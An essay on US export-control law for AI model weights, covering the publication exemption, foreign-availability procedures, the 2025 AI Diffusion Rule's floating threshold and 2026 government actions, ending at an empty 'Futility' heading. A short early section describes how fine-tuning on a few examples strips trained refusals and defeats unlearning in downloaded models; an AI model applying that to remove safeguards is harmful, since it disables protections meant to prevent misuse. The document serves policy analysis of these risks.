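# Availability-based decontrol of AI model weights and the incentive to leak or release early

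## Background: model weights, export controls and the exemption for public material

Availability-based decontrol means lifting a legal restriction on an item because the item, or something comparable, is already publicly available. US export rules have long worked this way for books, research papers and much freely downloadable software. The practice has become contentious in AI policy, where it concerns model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Critics argue that it lets whoever distributes first decide what stays restricted, whether that is a leaker, a foreign developer, or a company that publishes before a restriction takes effect. Defenders answer that a licence requirement cannot recover copies that people already have.

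### Weights and what a copy allows

A language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps, and a set of weights, the numbers those steps use. In training, the developer feeds the model examples, measures its prediction errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them, repeating this an enormous number of times. The resulting weights, of which a large model has billions, store what the model has learned. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the weights and architecture together as the entire functioning model. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), while copying the finished file costs almost nothing by comparison.

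Someone who holds a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, without an account and without the developer's knowledge. They can examine its internals, pass it on, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples to change its behaviour. Much of this is useful. Bengio and colleagues mention models adapted to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking, and users who run a model locally so that sensitive data never reaches a third party. But a copy is of little use without the hardware to run it, and the largest models need a great deal of it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that misuse of the very largest downloadable models is for this reason concentrated among well-resourced actors.

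Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and usually offers access through an app or a programming interface. "Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source", because most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and training code. Many also attach licence terms, which are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

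Using a hosted model differs from downloading one because the user does not receive the weights. The user sends a prompt over the internet, and the developer's servers run the model and return an answer. The developer can log or filter the exchange, close the user's account, or switch the model off.

The US Commerce Department used that last power on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The department ended the directive on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending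 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). If Anthropic had already published the weights of either model, the same letter could have shut down the hosted service but not the downloaded copies.

### Why nobody can recall a release

Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can make a published model closed again. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues think hinders many casual wrongdoers, but this doesn't remove copies that people have stored privately or posted elsewhere. Flaws are also harder to fix once the weights are published, because the company can only offer a new version and hope that people adopt it, whereas a company that hosts its model can fix it for all users at once.

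*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists five properties that set downloadable weights apart. Users gain broader access, more room for customisation, and the ability to adapt and run the model locally. Developers lose the ability to rescind access and the ability to monitor or moderate use. Both the gains and the losses arise because the user has full control of a copy.

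Safeguards are also easier to remove once a model's weights can be downloaded. A hosted model typically has filters that check its inputs and outputs, and it has been trained to refuse certain requests. Anyone running a downloaded copy can leave out the filters. The trained refusals remain in the weights, but fine-tuning can remove them. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples is enough, and that an attacker can prompt the model to write them. Developers have also tried "unlearning", which is training meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Researchers have defeated leading versions of it by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

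Researchers still dispute whether any safeguard can survive once outsiders have a model's weights. The most promising approach has been to filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that such filtering can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, and Tse and colleagues rank it among the most durable defences available. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) casts doubt on this. With few resources, its experiments reproduced a filtered model's apparent resistance in an unfiltered one by changing only how the model's parameters are expressed, which suggests that the filtering itself may contribute little or nothing.

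Most users have neither the skill nor the wish to strip a model of its safeguards, but one competent team can do it and post the altered copy for everyone else. However, stripping safeguards exposes only the abilities a model has. When OpenAI fine-tuned its own open-weight gpt-oss models the way an attacker would, it reported that the results stayed below its threshold for high capability. Release is irrevocable for any model, but how dangerous it is depends on the model.

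All of this also applies to a leak, meaning the distribution of weights without permission from the party entitled to release them. A stolen closed-weight model may well be the worse case, since Bengio and colleagues note that closed-weight models are more capable on average, and their developers may not have prepared any protection for a copy outside their own servers.

### How an export control works

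An export control is a legal requirement to get permission before sending a listed item abroad or releasing it to foreign persons. The main US rules for goods with both civilian and military uses are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

BIS assigns sensitive goods, software and technology a classification number on the Commerce Control List, mostly by their technical characteristics. An exporter checks this number against a chart of countries to see whether the item needs a licence for its destination. The recipient and intended use also matter, so even an unlisted consumer product may need a licence if it is bound for an embargoed country or a prohibited purpose (BIS, 2020). When a licence is needed, the exporter applies to BIS, which grants or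 refuses it.

BIS can also act faster by writing privately to a single company to inform it that a particular export now needs a licence, as it did with Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes these "is-informed" letters as a fairly regular tool against semiconductor sales to China.

Export controls can apply even when nothing crosses a border. Under the "deemed export" rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

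Export controls also include exemptions. For example, a BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026 that covers advanced computing chips and related equipment. Among other changes, sellers now need a licence to send these items to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer qualifies for an exclusion for companies headquartered in the United States (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

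Export controls on AI have focused on chips, with only a brief and partial place for weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration created listing 4E091 for the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule that contained it. Rozenshtein nonetheless regards weights as the cleanest fit for export control law, because they "are the actual technology item itself". Hosted access fits much less well. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes what crosses the border in that case as "access to capability rather than possession of technology", and lawyers disagree over whether that is an export at all.

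Decontrol is the removal of an item from a control. An agency can decide to decontrol an item, for example by removing its entry from a control list. Decontrol can also happen automatically, when circumstances change so that the rule's wording no longer covers the item.

### The exemption for public material and the complaint against it

The exemption for public material is automatic. Under the current text of the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software falls outside the EAR once it has been "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a website open to the public is enough. The publisher does not have to apply, and no official has to find that the publication was harmless. Guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) explained that the rules also do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question",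 so a researcher needed no licence for the act of publishing. The exemption rests partly on the futility of guarding what everyone has and partly on the value of free access to information. The same section keeps some published encryption software and certain files for making firearms under control.

Critics object that anyone who makes a model's weights public frees them from export controls for everyone. An agency may spend months deciding which models are too dangerous to export freely, and a single upload then puts one of them beyond its reach. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection to the January 2025 rule, which controlled certain closed weights and excluded published ones. With most technologies, a regulator could at least try to reverse such an outcome, but an upload of weights is permanent, so restoring the control later would not retrieve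 the file. Critics add that such a rule may give a company or leaker who wants to escape a restriction a reason to distribute weights early.

In a hypothetical case, two companies, Alder and Birch, have trained models using 2 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations respectively. From 1 March, a new rule will require a licence to export the weights of any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The rule exempts published weights and any model that took no more operations than the largest model already published.

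If both companies keep their weights private, both need a licence from 1 March. If Birch instead posts its weights on a public website in February, its model is exempt because it is published. Publication also raises the effective threshold from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26, without any official choosing the new number, so Alder's unpublished model is exempt too. The result would be the same if an employee had posted Birch's weights against the company's wishes, provided that the rule depends only on whether the weights are available.

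Small changes in the rule's wording can affect which models need a licence. If the rule exempted only the published file, Birch's model would be exempt, but Alder's would still need a licence. If the rule disregarded leaks, the employee's upload would not change the licence requirement, even though foreign buyers would have the weights.

How far the complaint holds for real models therefore depends partly on what counts as available, who can make weights available, and who gains when they do. Weights that anyone can download without conditions are the easy case, but weights may also circulate under a restrictive licence, among approved researchers, or on file-sharing networks after a leak. Section 734.7 does not specify who must publish, and a foreign developer may be able to release a comparable model without US government permission. Birch loses the exclusive use of an expensive asset when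 it publishes, while Alder gets its exemption without giving anything up, so it is not obvious that the exemption gives whoever uploads the weights much reason to do so.

The rule might be written differently. The exceptions for encryption and firearm files show that regulators can keep control over something already on the internet, at least in law. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they are public, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

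## What counts as available: publication, mass-market sale and foreign supply

Under US export law, an item may count as available because someone has published it, because a company sells it to the general public, or because buyers can get something comparable abroad. These tests work differently, but a control may lapse or loosen under any of them.

| | Publication | Mass-market sale of encryption | Foreign availability |
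|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers decontrol | The public can get the item and pass it on | A company sells the product to anyone who wants it | Buyers can get a comparable item from a foreign source |
| Who can bring it about | Anyone with a copy | The seller | A foreign supplier, if the Commerce Department accepts the evidence |
| Must an official decide? | No | For some products | Yes |
| Is there a way back? | No set procedure | Probably, for future sales | Yes, officials can revise the finding |
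| What becomes free | The published item | The product on sale | Comparable items, including ones nobody has published |

### Publication

The eCFR text of section 734.7(a) gives five examples of how an item can become available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and so leave the EAR:

- offering subscriptions to any individual who wants one
- placing the material in a library or other collection open to the public
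- distributing it without limit at a conference, trade show or similar gathering that the interested public can attend
- disseminating it to the public in any other form, including on a public website
- submitting it to journal editors, reviewers, co-authors, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, with the intention that it will become public if accepted

The list is illustrative, so other routes may qualify. A paid subscription is enough if anyone can buy it. The last example is the broadest because it covers material that the public cannot read yet. It includes computer-readable datasets and algorithms, so a developer might argue that it also covers weights sent to reviewers with a paper.

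The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted the present wording in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) and explained in the preamble that neither copyright nor ordinary property rights in the physical medium count as restrictions on dissemination. Otherwise, most books on sale in a shop would fail the test.

Some commenters on the draft rule anticipated the complaint that critics now make about model weights. One called internet posting a "loophole" because the site might be obscure and the rule set no minimum time for the material to stay up. Another warned of intentional abuse. BIS replied only that material meeting the definition is not subject to the regulations.

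Section 734.7 also has no procedure for returning a published item to control. If a website removed a file after an hour, an exporter could still argue that someone "has made" it available. BIS can amend the section to keep a whole class of items under control, as it has for some encryption software and firearm files, but that takes a new rule.

Other countries use much the same test. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among some forty states, including the United States, Japan, India, Russia and most of Europe but not China, to control exports of arms and dual-use goods. Its *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) exempts technology and software "in the public domain", which it defines as available without restrictions on further dissemination other than copyright. BIS described its own definition as substantially the same as Wassenaar's and those of the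 international groups that control nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological exports. If a Wassenaar member added model weights to its dual-use controls, published weights would therefore be exempt unless the member wrote an exception. Members last agreed changes to the lists in December 2025, and the date on which changes take effect may vary by country, according to the Arrangement's *Control Lists* page.

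### Mass-market sale

The Wassenaar lists also exempt most retail software. A program qualifies if retailers sell it from stock without restriction, whether over the counter, by mail, electronically or by telephone, and if users can install it without substantial help from the supplier. The exemption doesn't cover information security software, including encryption, which has a separate provision called the Cryptography Note.

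The US version of that note at first excluded products with stronger encryption. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2002) opened mass-market treatment to all encryption products, including those with symmetric keys longer than 64 bits, which are harder to guess. After a 30-day review by BIS, a company could export such a product to most destinations without a licence. BIS's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) then let sellers self-classify products of lesser national security concern and report once a year. Makers of encryption chips, code libraries and toolkits still had to file a request and wait 30 days.

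Mass-market status relaxes the controls on an encryption product but does not remove it from the EAR. The product moves to a less restricted category, and exports to a few destinations still need a licence. According to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), mass-market software stops being subject to the EAR only if the company also makes it publicly available, for example as a free app, and only after BIS or the company has properly classified it.

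A seller gets the relaxation by selling its product to everyone, and the relaxation doesn't extend to a rival's product. Mass-market status depends on how the product is sold, so a company that withdrew its product from general sale and supplied only chosen customers would presumably lose the status for later sales.

BIS has no equivalent test for weights, and the Wassenaar retail exemption might not cover them either, because it applies to software and not to technology. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. The January 2025 listing for weights, 4E091, also classified them as technology, which the letter E marks in a US control number. If a future rule kept that classification, the retail exemption would not free weights sold to the general public. Publishing the weights would free them, because the publication test covers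 both technology and software.

### Foreign availability

Foreign availability procedures exist for cases where a US company loses a sale because of an export control, but the customer gets an equivalent product anyway. For example, the US company might need a licence to sell a machine to a customer in China, while a foreign firm can sell that customer an equivalent machine without one.

The current procedure is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 768*, a part of the EAR. The Secretary of Commerce must find that the foreign item meets four criteria:

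- **Available in fact:** the destination country produces the item or can get it from a third country.
- **Non-US source:** the supplier is outside US jurisdiction.
- **Sufficient quantity:** there is enough of the item to make the US control ineffective. For China and other "controlled countries", this means enough to meet the country's military needs.
- **Comparable quality:** the item has the characteristics specified in the US control list and resembles the US item in function, technological approach, performance, service life and any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control.

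An exporter can start the process by submitting evidence such as catalogues, sales receipts, eyewitness reports or an independent comparison of the two products. One of the government's technical advisory committees can also certify that an item is available to a controlled country, or the Secretary can open an assessment without a request. BIS then gathers its own evidence and consults the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies. The Secretary must decide an exporter's case within four months of its opening.

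If the Secretary finds foreign availability, the national security control ends unless the President overrides the finding. An override lasts six months and can be extended by twelve. It requires the US government to negotiate with the supplier's government to cut off the supply. If the talks fail, BIS must decontrol the item. BIS can reopen a finding, and the Secretary can restore the control if the foreign supply disappears.

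The procedure is dated. Part 768 still counts Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania as controlled countries, although they now belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and it refers to COCOM, the Arrangement's Cold War predecessor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Assessments Q&A Guidance*, which mentions an assessment involving China in 2014–2015, still cites the Export Administration Act of 1979 as the source of the agency's authority. Congress repealed most of that Act in 2018 through the Export Control Reform Act.

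The 2018 Act is less demanding. As set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021), it requires the Secretary to set up a process for assessing whether a foreign item is comparable in quality and available in sufficient quantities to make a US control ineffective. The process must include "a mechanism to address that disparity", but the Act does not specify decontrol as that mechanism. Its statement of policy describes unilateral controls on items widely available abroad as generally less effective, and would limit them to protecting specific US security and foreign policy interests. The firm duty to decontrol appears to come from Part 768, which BIS could rewrite.

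Part 768 applies only to national security controls, so a finding of foreign availability would not by itself lift foreign policy controls. It also excludes encryption items that the government moved from the munitions list to the Commerce Control List in 1996. Officials who wanted to keep weights out of the procedure could cite that exclusion as a precedent.

### Hard cases

Releases of weights often fall between a private file and an unconditional download. The cases below assume that a rule requires a licence to export the weights of advanced models, and that the publication and foreign availability tests apply as they stand now.

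A developer might post weights on a public website under a licence that forbids commercial use. Section 734.7 concerns restrictions on passing the item on, not limits on its use. If the licence lets people share the file on the same terms, the weights probably count as published. If it forbids sharing, the answer is less clear. The developer could argue that copyright does not count as a restriction and that the ban only exercises copyright. An official could reply that users also accepted the ban as a contract, which BIS's 2016 explanation did not mention. The practical difference is small, because anyone can download the file in either case.

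Some developers require people to fill in a registration form with their name and email address before they provide the download link. If everyone who fills in the form gets the file and may share it, this resembles a subscription open to any individual, and the weights are probably published. But if the developer reviews each request and refuses some, as Meta did with its first LLaMA models in 2023, the public does not have access. A promise by each recipient not to share the file would also count against publication.

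If an employee or hacker steals a company's weights and posts them on a public site, the most natural reading of section 734.7 is that the weights count as published, though the thief may face prosecution. The section's definition of "published" does not require the owner's consent. When a commenter raised the case of someone other than the rightful owner posting information, the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that the definition did not address it and noted that other laws and regulations did.

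A lawyer could counter that stolen weights are still subject to a restriction on dissemination, because the company never agreed to let anyone pass the file on. BIS ruled out copyright as a relevant restriction but did not discuss trade secrets. This argument would improve the company's legal position, but it would not reduce the number of people who have the file.

The foreign availability test is less useful to a thief. A person abroad who distributes stolen US weights is literally a source outside US jurisdiction, but BIS also considers how far a foreign item depends on US technology, and a copy of a US company's model depends on it entirely.

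If a Chinese developer posts a model that gets similar scores to a closed-weight US model on standard tests, the US model's weights still do not count as published under section 734.7, because the two models' weights are different numbers.

The US developer could still claim foreign availability, and three of the four criteria would be easy to meet. The source is foreign, the file is available in any country with an internet connection, and the supply of copies is effectively unlimited. The "sufficient quantity" criterion is harder to meet for machine tools, which a factory has to build one at a time. An official could object that a foreign military lacks the hardware to run the model, but that would be an argument for controlling chips rather than weights, since the US weights need hardware too.

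The dispute would then be mostly about comparable quality. Similar test scores are evidence of similar performance, but Part 768 also counts technological approach and any attribute relevant to the purpose of the control. If BIS controlled the US model because it could find flaws in software, a foreign model that matched its general knowledge but was much worse at finding flaws should not qualify. Officials would need to test both models for that ability.

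**A hosted model open to everyone.** Harvard Law Review suggests that section 734.7's exception for widely disseminated software gave Anthropic a plausible way out of the June 2026 directive. That exception is hard to apply to hosted access, because millions of people may use a model without having a copy to pass on. If anything is published here, it is more likely to be the model's answers than its weights.

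### Freeing an item and freeing its rivals

When a company publishes a model's weights, the government gives up its licence requirement only for those weights, which foreign buyers can already download. The model's unreleased successor stays under control, as do any improved version the company keeps for paying customers and any training methods it has not disclosed. A competitor's model also stays under control, however similar it is to the published one.

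A finding of foreign availability goes further, because it decontrols a US item that may never have left its owner's servers. Part 768 also requires the Secretary to decontrol similar items whose technical parameters do not exceed those of the first item. If this applied to weights, one successful claim about a leading model could decontrol every similar but less capable US model, including those of companies that took no part in the case.

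The complaint that whoever distributes first sets the rule is strongest here. A licence requirement can still keep an unpublished file from foreign buyers. Lifting it does little harm if the foreign model is a true substitute, but if the comparison is wrong, foreign buyers gain a capability they did not have. The beneficiaries also give nothing up, like Alder in the earlier example.

Part 768 partly guards against this. A US company cannot establish foreign availability by publishing its own model, since the source must be foreign, and BIS treats a lack of financial or administrative links to US companies as evidence that a supplier is independent. Officials must also compare the items, and the President can temporarily override the result. A floating threshold, which rises with the best published model, can remove controls on rival models without any of these checks.

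## A threshold that rises with the best published model: US rules from 2025 to 2026

In January 2025, the US government added a threshold for model weights to its export rules that would rise with the best published model. It withdrew the threshold four months later, before any company had to comply. Its two later measures on AI models, an order against Anthropic in June 2026 and a voluntary review framework that August, had no such threshold, though availability was part of the argument over both.

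### What the AI Diffusion Rule controlled

BIS issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of the rule dealt with chips, but entry 4E091 covered the weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations, unless one of its exclusions applied.

The entry included instructions for counting operations. For a simple network, BIS counted two operations per weight when a training example passes forward through the network and four more when the error passes back, so training a model with P weights on D examples takes about 6 × P × D operations. A model with a trillion weights therefore reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion examples, which for a language model are words or parts of words. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence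 Diffusion Framework* (2025), 10^26 operations was roughly double the number used to train the most advanced models of the time.

BIS set the threshold at 10^26 training operations partly because it judged that models below that level were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so controlling them would be ineffective. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

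Above the threshold, an exporter needed a licence for every destination, and BIS would presume denial for most recipients because a single diverted copy could spread worldwide. But companies headquartered in the United States or in eighteen partner countries and territories, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive weights without a licence if they stored them securely and kept them out of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. The rule also applied to closed weights trained abroad on chips made with US technology. It added no restrictions on using a model through an app or API.

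### Published weights and models built on them

Note 1 to the entry excluded published weights, using the general definition of "published" in the export regulations. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks "for now". For example, small research groups could study the safety of open-weight models, and small companies had used them to build some of the best translation software.

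Note 1 also excluded some private models. A company could train a published model further and export the result without publishing it or obtaining a licence, provided that the extra training used no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the floating threshold, whichever was higher. If the threshold rose to 3 × 10^26, a company could add up to 7.5 × 10^25 operations. The resulting model would still be exempt, though it might well be better than any published model.

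Publication also affected how developers counted operations when they trained one model partly on text generated by another. If more than ten percent of the training operations used unpublished text from a single model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that text. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training it.

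Suppose a developer trains a small model with 4 × 10^25 operations, mostly on unpublished text from a private model that took 8 × 10^25. The total is at least 1.2 × 10^26, so the small model exceeds the threshold. If someone had published the larger model's weights, the total would be 4 × 10^25 plus the operations used to generate the text, and the small model would probably be exempt.

### How the rule compared closed models with published ones

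Note 2 contained the floating threshold, which could exempt a closed-weight model even if its training took more than 10^26 operations. BIS wanted to reduce the rule's cost to closed-model developers. It also argued that nobody would have reason to divert a weaker closed model when a stronger one was available to everyone.

Two law firms described the comparison differently. Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs and Certain Closed AI Model* (2025) described the exempt models as "less powerful than the most advanced open-weight models", and BIS used similar words in its introduction to the rule. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* described them as models trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model.

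The text of Note 2 combines the two comparisons. An exporter would have to work through it as follows:

1. Identify the most advanced published model.
2. Estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. Capability here means performance on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", or standard tests.
3. Compare this estimate with the number of operations used to train the closed model. If the closed model took fewer, it is exempt.

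The capability of the best open-weight model sets the threshold, which is measured in training compute. Perkins Coie correctly described it as the minimum number of operations needed to match that model's performance. If that number is N, a closed model needs a licence when its training took at least 10^26 operations and at least N.

The difference matters because, as BIS noted, closed-model developers had private methods that produced more advanced capabilities with the same resources. Suppose N is 3 × 10^26, and a company uses such methods to train a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations that beats every published model. Thompson Hine's description would leave this model under control, but the rule's text exempts it. BIS's argument about diversion fails here because a thief would gain a better model than any published one.

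The text can also be too strict. A company that uses 4 × 10^26 operations to train a closed model still needs a licence, even if the model is worse than the best published one.

To give exporters certainty, BIS added that N "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". This would have made the threshold looser over time. Suppose N is 3 × 10^26 operations and researchers then find a method that halves the operations needed for any given level of capability. A company could use it to train a model with 2.9 × 10^26 operations that would previously have taken 5.8 × 10^26. The model would be more capable than the one that set the threshold, but the company could export it without a licence.

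### A worked example

Alder, the hypothetical company from earlier, has a closed-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. Alder needs a licence if every published model could be matched with 10^26 operations or fewer. The effect of a new publication depends on how good the published model is and how efficiently others could match it.

| What someone publishes | Operations it took | Operations needed to match it | New threshold | Does Alder need a licence? |
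|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best published model so far, trained efficiently | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | No |
| The best published model so far, trained wastefully | 3 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes |
| A wasteful model, weaker than one already published | 3 × 10^26 | Not relevant | 10^26 | Yes |
| The best published model so far, trained by a secret and very efficient method | 8 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 | No |

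In the first case, Alder's model drops out of 4E091 because of something another company did. BIS doesn't have to amend the entry, and no official has to find that Alder's model is harmless.

A company could not have lifted the controls on its rivals by spending heavily on a weak model and publishing the weights. If a better model had already been public, the weak one would have left the threshold unchanged, however much compute went into it. If the weak model had narrowly been the best published, it would have raised the threshold only to the number of operations an efficient developer would need to match it. The simplified rule in the earlier example would have allowed this tactic, because it depended only on the compute used to train the largest published model.

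The last row shows that a developer could raise the threshold above the compute it had used by releasing strong weights but keeping its training method secret, because Note 2 refers to the most efficient *published* methods. If the developer published the method at the same time, N would be 8 × 10^25 and the threshold would stay at 10^26.

The comparison also depended on which tests counted as widely used, and the entry did not name any. A developer could train a model to do well on popular tests without making it much more capable in general. An average across many tests could also hide the ability that worried officials, whereas the comparison for foreign availability would take that ability into account.

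Officials would still have had a role. Under Note 2, an exporter could classify its own model if it had BIS guidance or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy to rely on. Otherwise, it could ask BIS for a classification. A slow or unhelpful agency could therefore have delayed Alder's first export. But officials would only have estimated N and compared it with Alder's compute. Nothing in Note 2 allowed them to keep Alder's model under control because they thought it dangerous.

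The notes to 4E091 also did not specify who had to publish the weights. The rule's security conditions for data-centre operators, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, end with an exemption for "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". The word "intentional" does not appear in Note 1 or Note 2. If leaked weights count as published, a leak could have raised the threshold just as an authorised release could.

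### Rescission before anyone had to comply

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Harvard Law Review reports that on 13 May the Commerce Department, now under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement.

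BIS (2025) listed the formal rescission on its regulatory agenda, but on 27 August 2026 the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still contained a licence exception that mentioned 4E091. The 4E091 entry had no practical force by then. No exporter ever had to calculate N, and no court or agency had to decide whether a particular release had raised the threshold.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* seems to overstate the effect of the exemptions in the rule as BIS issued it when it argues that they made the control on weights "largely symbolic". If BIS was right that no published model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, the floating threshold had probably not yet exempted any closed model that the entry would otherwise have covered. The next generation of leading closed models would have needed licences for export to most of the world. The criticism would have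 become stronger as published models improved, because the controls would have covered only models trained with more compute than was needed to match the best published model.

BIS intended the control to be narrow. It expected powerful models to remain available from foreign sources and thought controls on general-purpose models behind the frontier would be ineffective. It wanted time to understand each new generation and develop safeguards before the weights spread. A floating threshold gives officials that time if published models are well behind closed ones, but very little if they catch up quickly.

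The two exclusions also differed in scope. Published weights are outside the export regulations altogether, whereas a closed model exempt under Note 2 would have been outside only entry 4E091. BIS could still have required a licence for it by writing privately to Alder.

### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June 2026 order against Anthropic was such a letter. It required a licence for foreign nationals to access Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and contained no compute threshold or comparison with published models.

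Its legal basis was unusual. Harvard Law Review notes that the department cited a section of the regulations on military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to foreign nationals in general. The department did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology.

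The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule controlled copies of weights but put no new limits on hosted access, which BIS saw as a way to spread the benefits of advanced models while managing the risks. The 2026 order went further and restricted hosted access. A lawsuit filed on 23 June argued that the department had no power to restrict access in this way, because giving someone access to a hosted model does not release the technology.

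Anthropic objected to the order, arguing in part that other publicly available models showed the same capability. This argument concerns marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what existing models and tools pose. If foreign users could get the same help elsewhere, cutting them off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would achieve little.

The strength of Anthropic's argument depends on what "available" means. If the comparable models were open-weight, the government could not have withdrawn them. If they were hosted models from other US companies, the government could have sent those companies similar letters, and the argument might show only that the order was too narrow.

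The department ended the order on 30 June, after tests of a new safeguard. Availability does not seem to have decided the outcome, because Anthropic had already made its argument and the order stayed in force until there was a safeguard to test. Also, if officials had fully accepted the argument, a safeguard on Anthropic's models would not have resolved their concern, since other companies' models would still have the same capability. Officials may still have given availability some weight when deciding how much protection to ask for.

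Availability had no automatic legal effect either. Anthropic had not published the weights, and the letter had no provision that would lift the restriction if a comparable model appeared. The foreign availability procedure can take four months, so it would have been too slow to affect an order that lasted eighteen days. The order also ended too soon to settle whether the exemption for published software could ever cover a hosted model.

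The 2025 rule and the 2026 order therefore had opposite weaknesses. Under the rule, a stranger's upload could have lifted the control on Alder's model even if officials had good reason to keep it. Anthropic had to persuade the department to lift the order's controls on its models, and could not remove them just by showing that an equivalent was available, even an exact one.

### The voluntary framework of August 2026

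In August 2026 the US government introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models. According to press accounts, it covers only closed-weight models and states that it does not restrict open-weight models already released.

The framework followed an industry campaign. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that 77 companies and organisations had signed a letter asking the US government to avoid broad or premature restrictions on open-weight models. The disclaimer gave them at least part of what they asked for.

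There is a practical case for this scope. Reviewers cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, and Chinese developers can keep publishing strong models without taking part. Reviewing closed models can also give early warning. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted in its July 2024 report on open-weight models that closed models' abilities were good indicators of what open models might do later. It recommended audits of certain closed models, especially those more capable than advanced open-weight models.

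NTIA used the best open-weight models to identify closed models that deserved closer examination. BIS made a similar comparison in the AI Diffusion Rule, using the best published model to decide which closed models no longer needed a licence. A mistake by NTIA would mean a missed or unnecessary audit, while a mistake by BIS could let weights leave the country permanently.

The obvious criticism is that the framework concentrates on hosted models, which are the easiest to control later because developers can still change or withdraw them. A review would be most useful after a developer has finished a model it intends to release but before it publishes the weights. If the framework applies only to models that will remain closed, no review will happen at that stage.

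For now, this gap gives companies little reason to release early. A company that dislikes the review can decline to take part without giving away an expensive model. The framework, as the press describes it, also doesn't exempt competitors when someone else publishes. The incentive would be stronger if the government made the review compulsory but kept its present scope, because companies could then avoid it by publishing their weights.

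## The case for decontrolling what is already available

Defenders of decontrol mainly argue that controlling an available item is futile, loses the controlling country sales and influence, burdens lawful users more than determined adversaries, and restricts free speech.

These arguments can support two different claims. The first is that a particular item can no longer be contained, so requiring a licence for it is pointless. The second is that comparable items should therefore be decontrolled too, including ones that nobody has published. If Birch publishes its weights, the first claim covers Birch's model and the second covers Alder's comparable, unpublished model, so an argument can be convincing for Birch's model but weak for Alder's.

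### Futility

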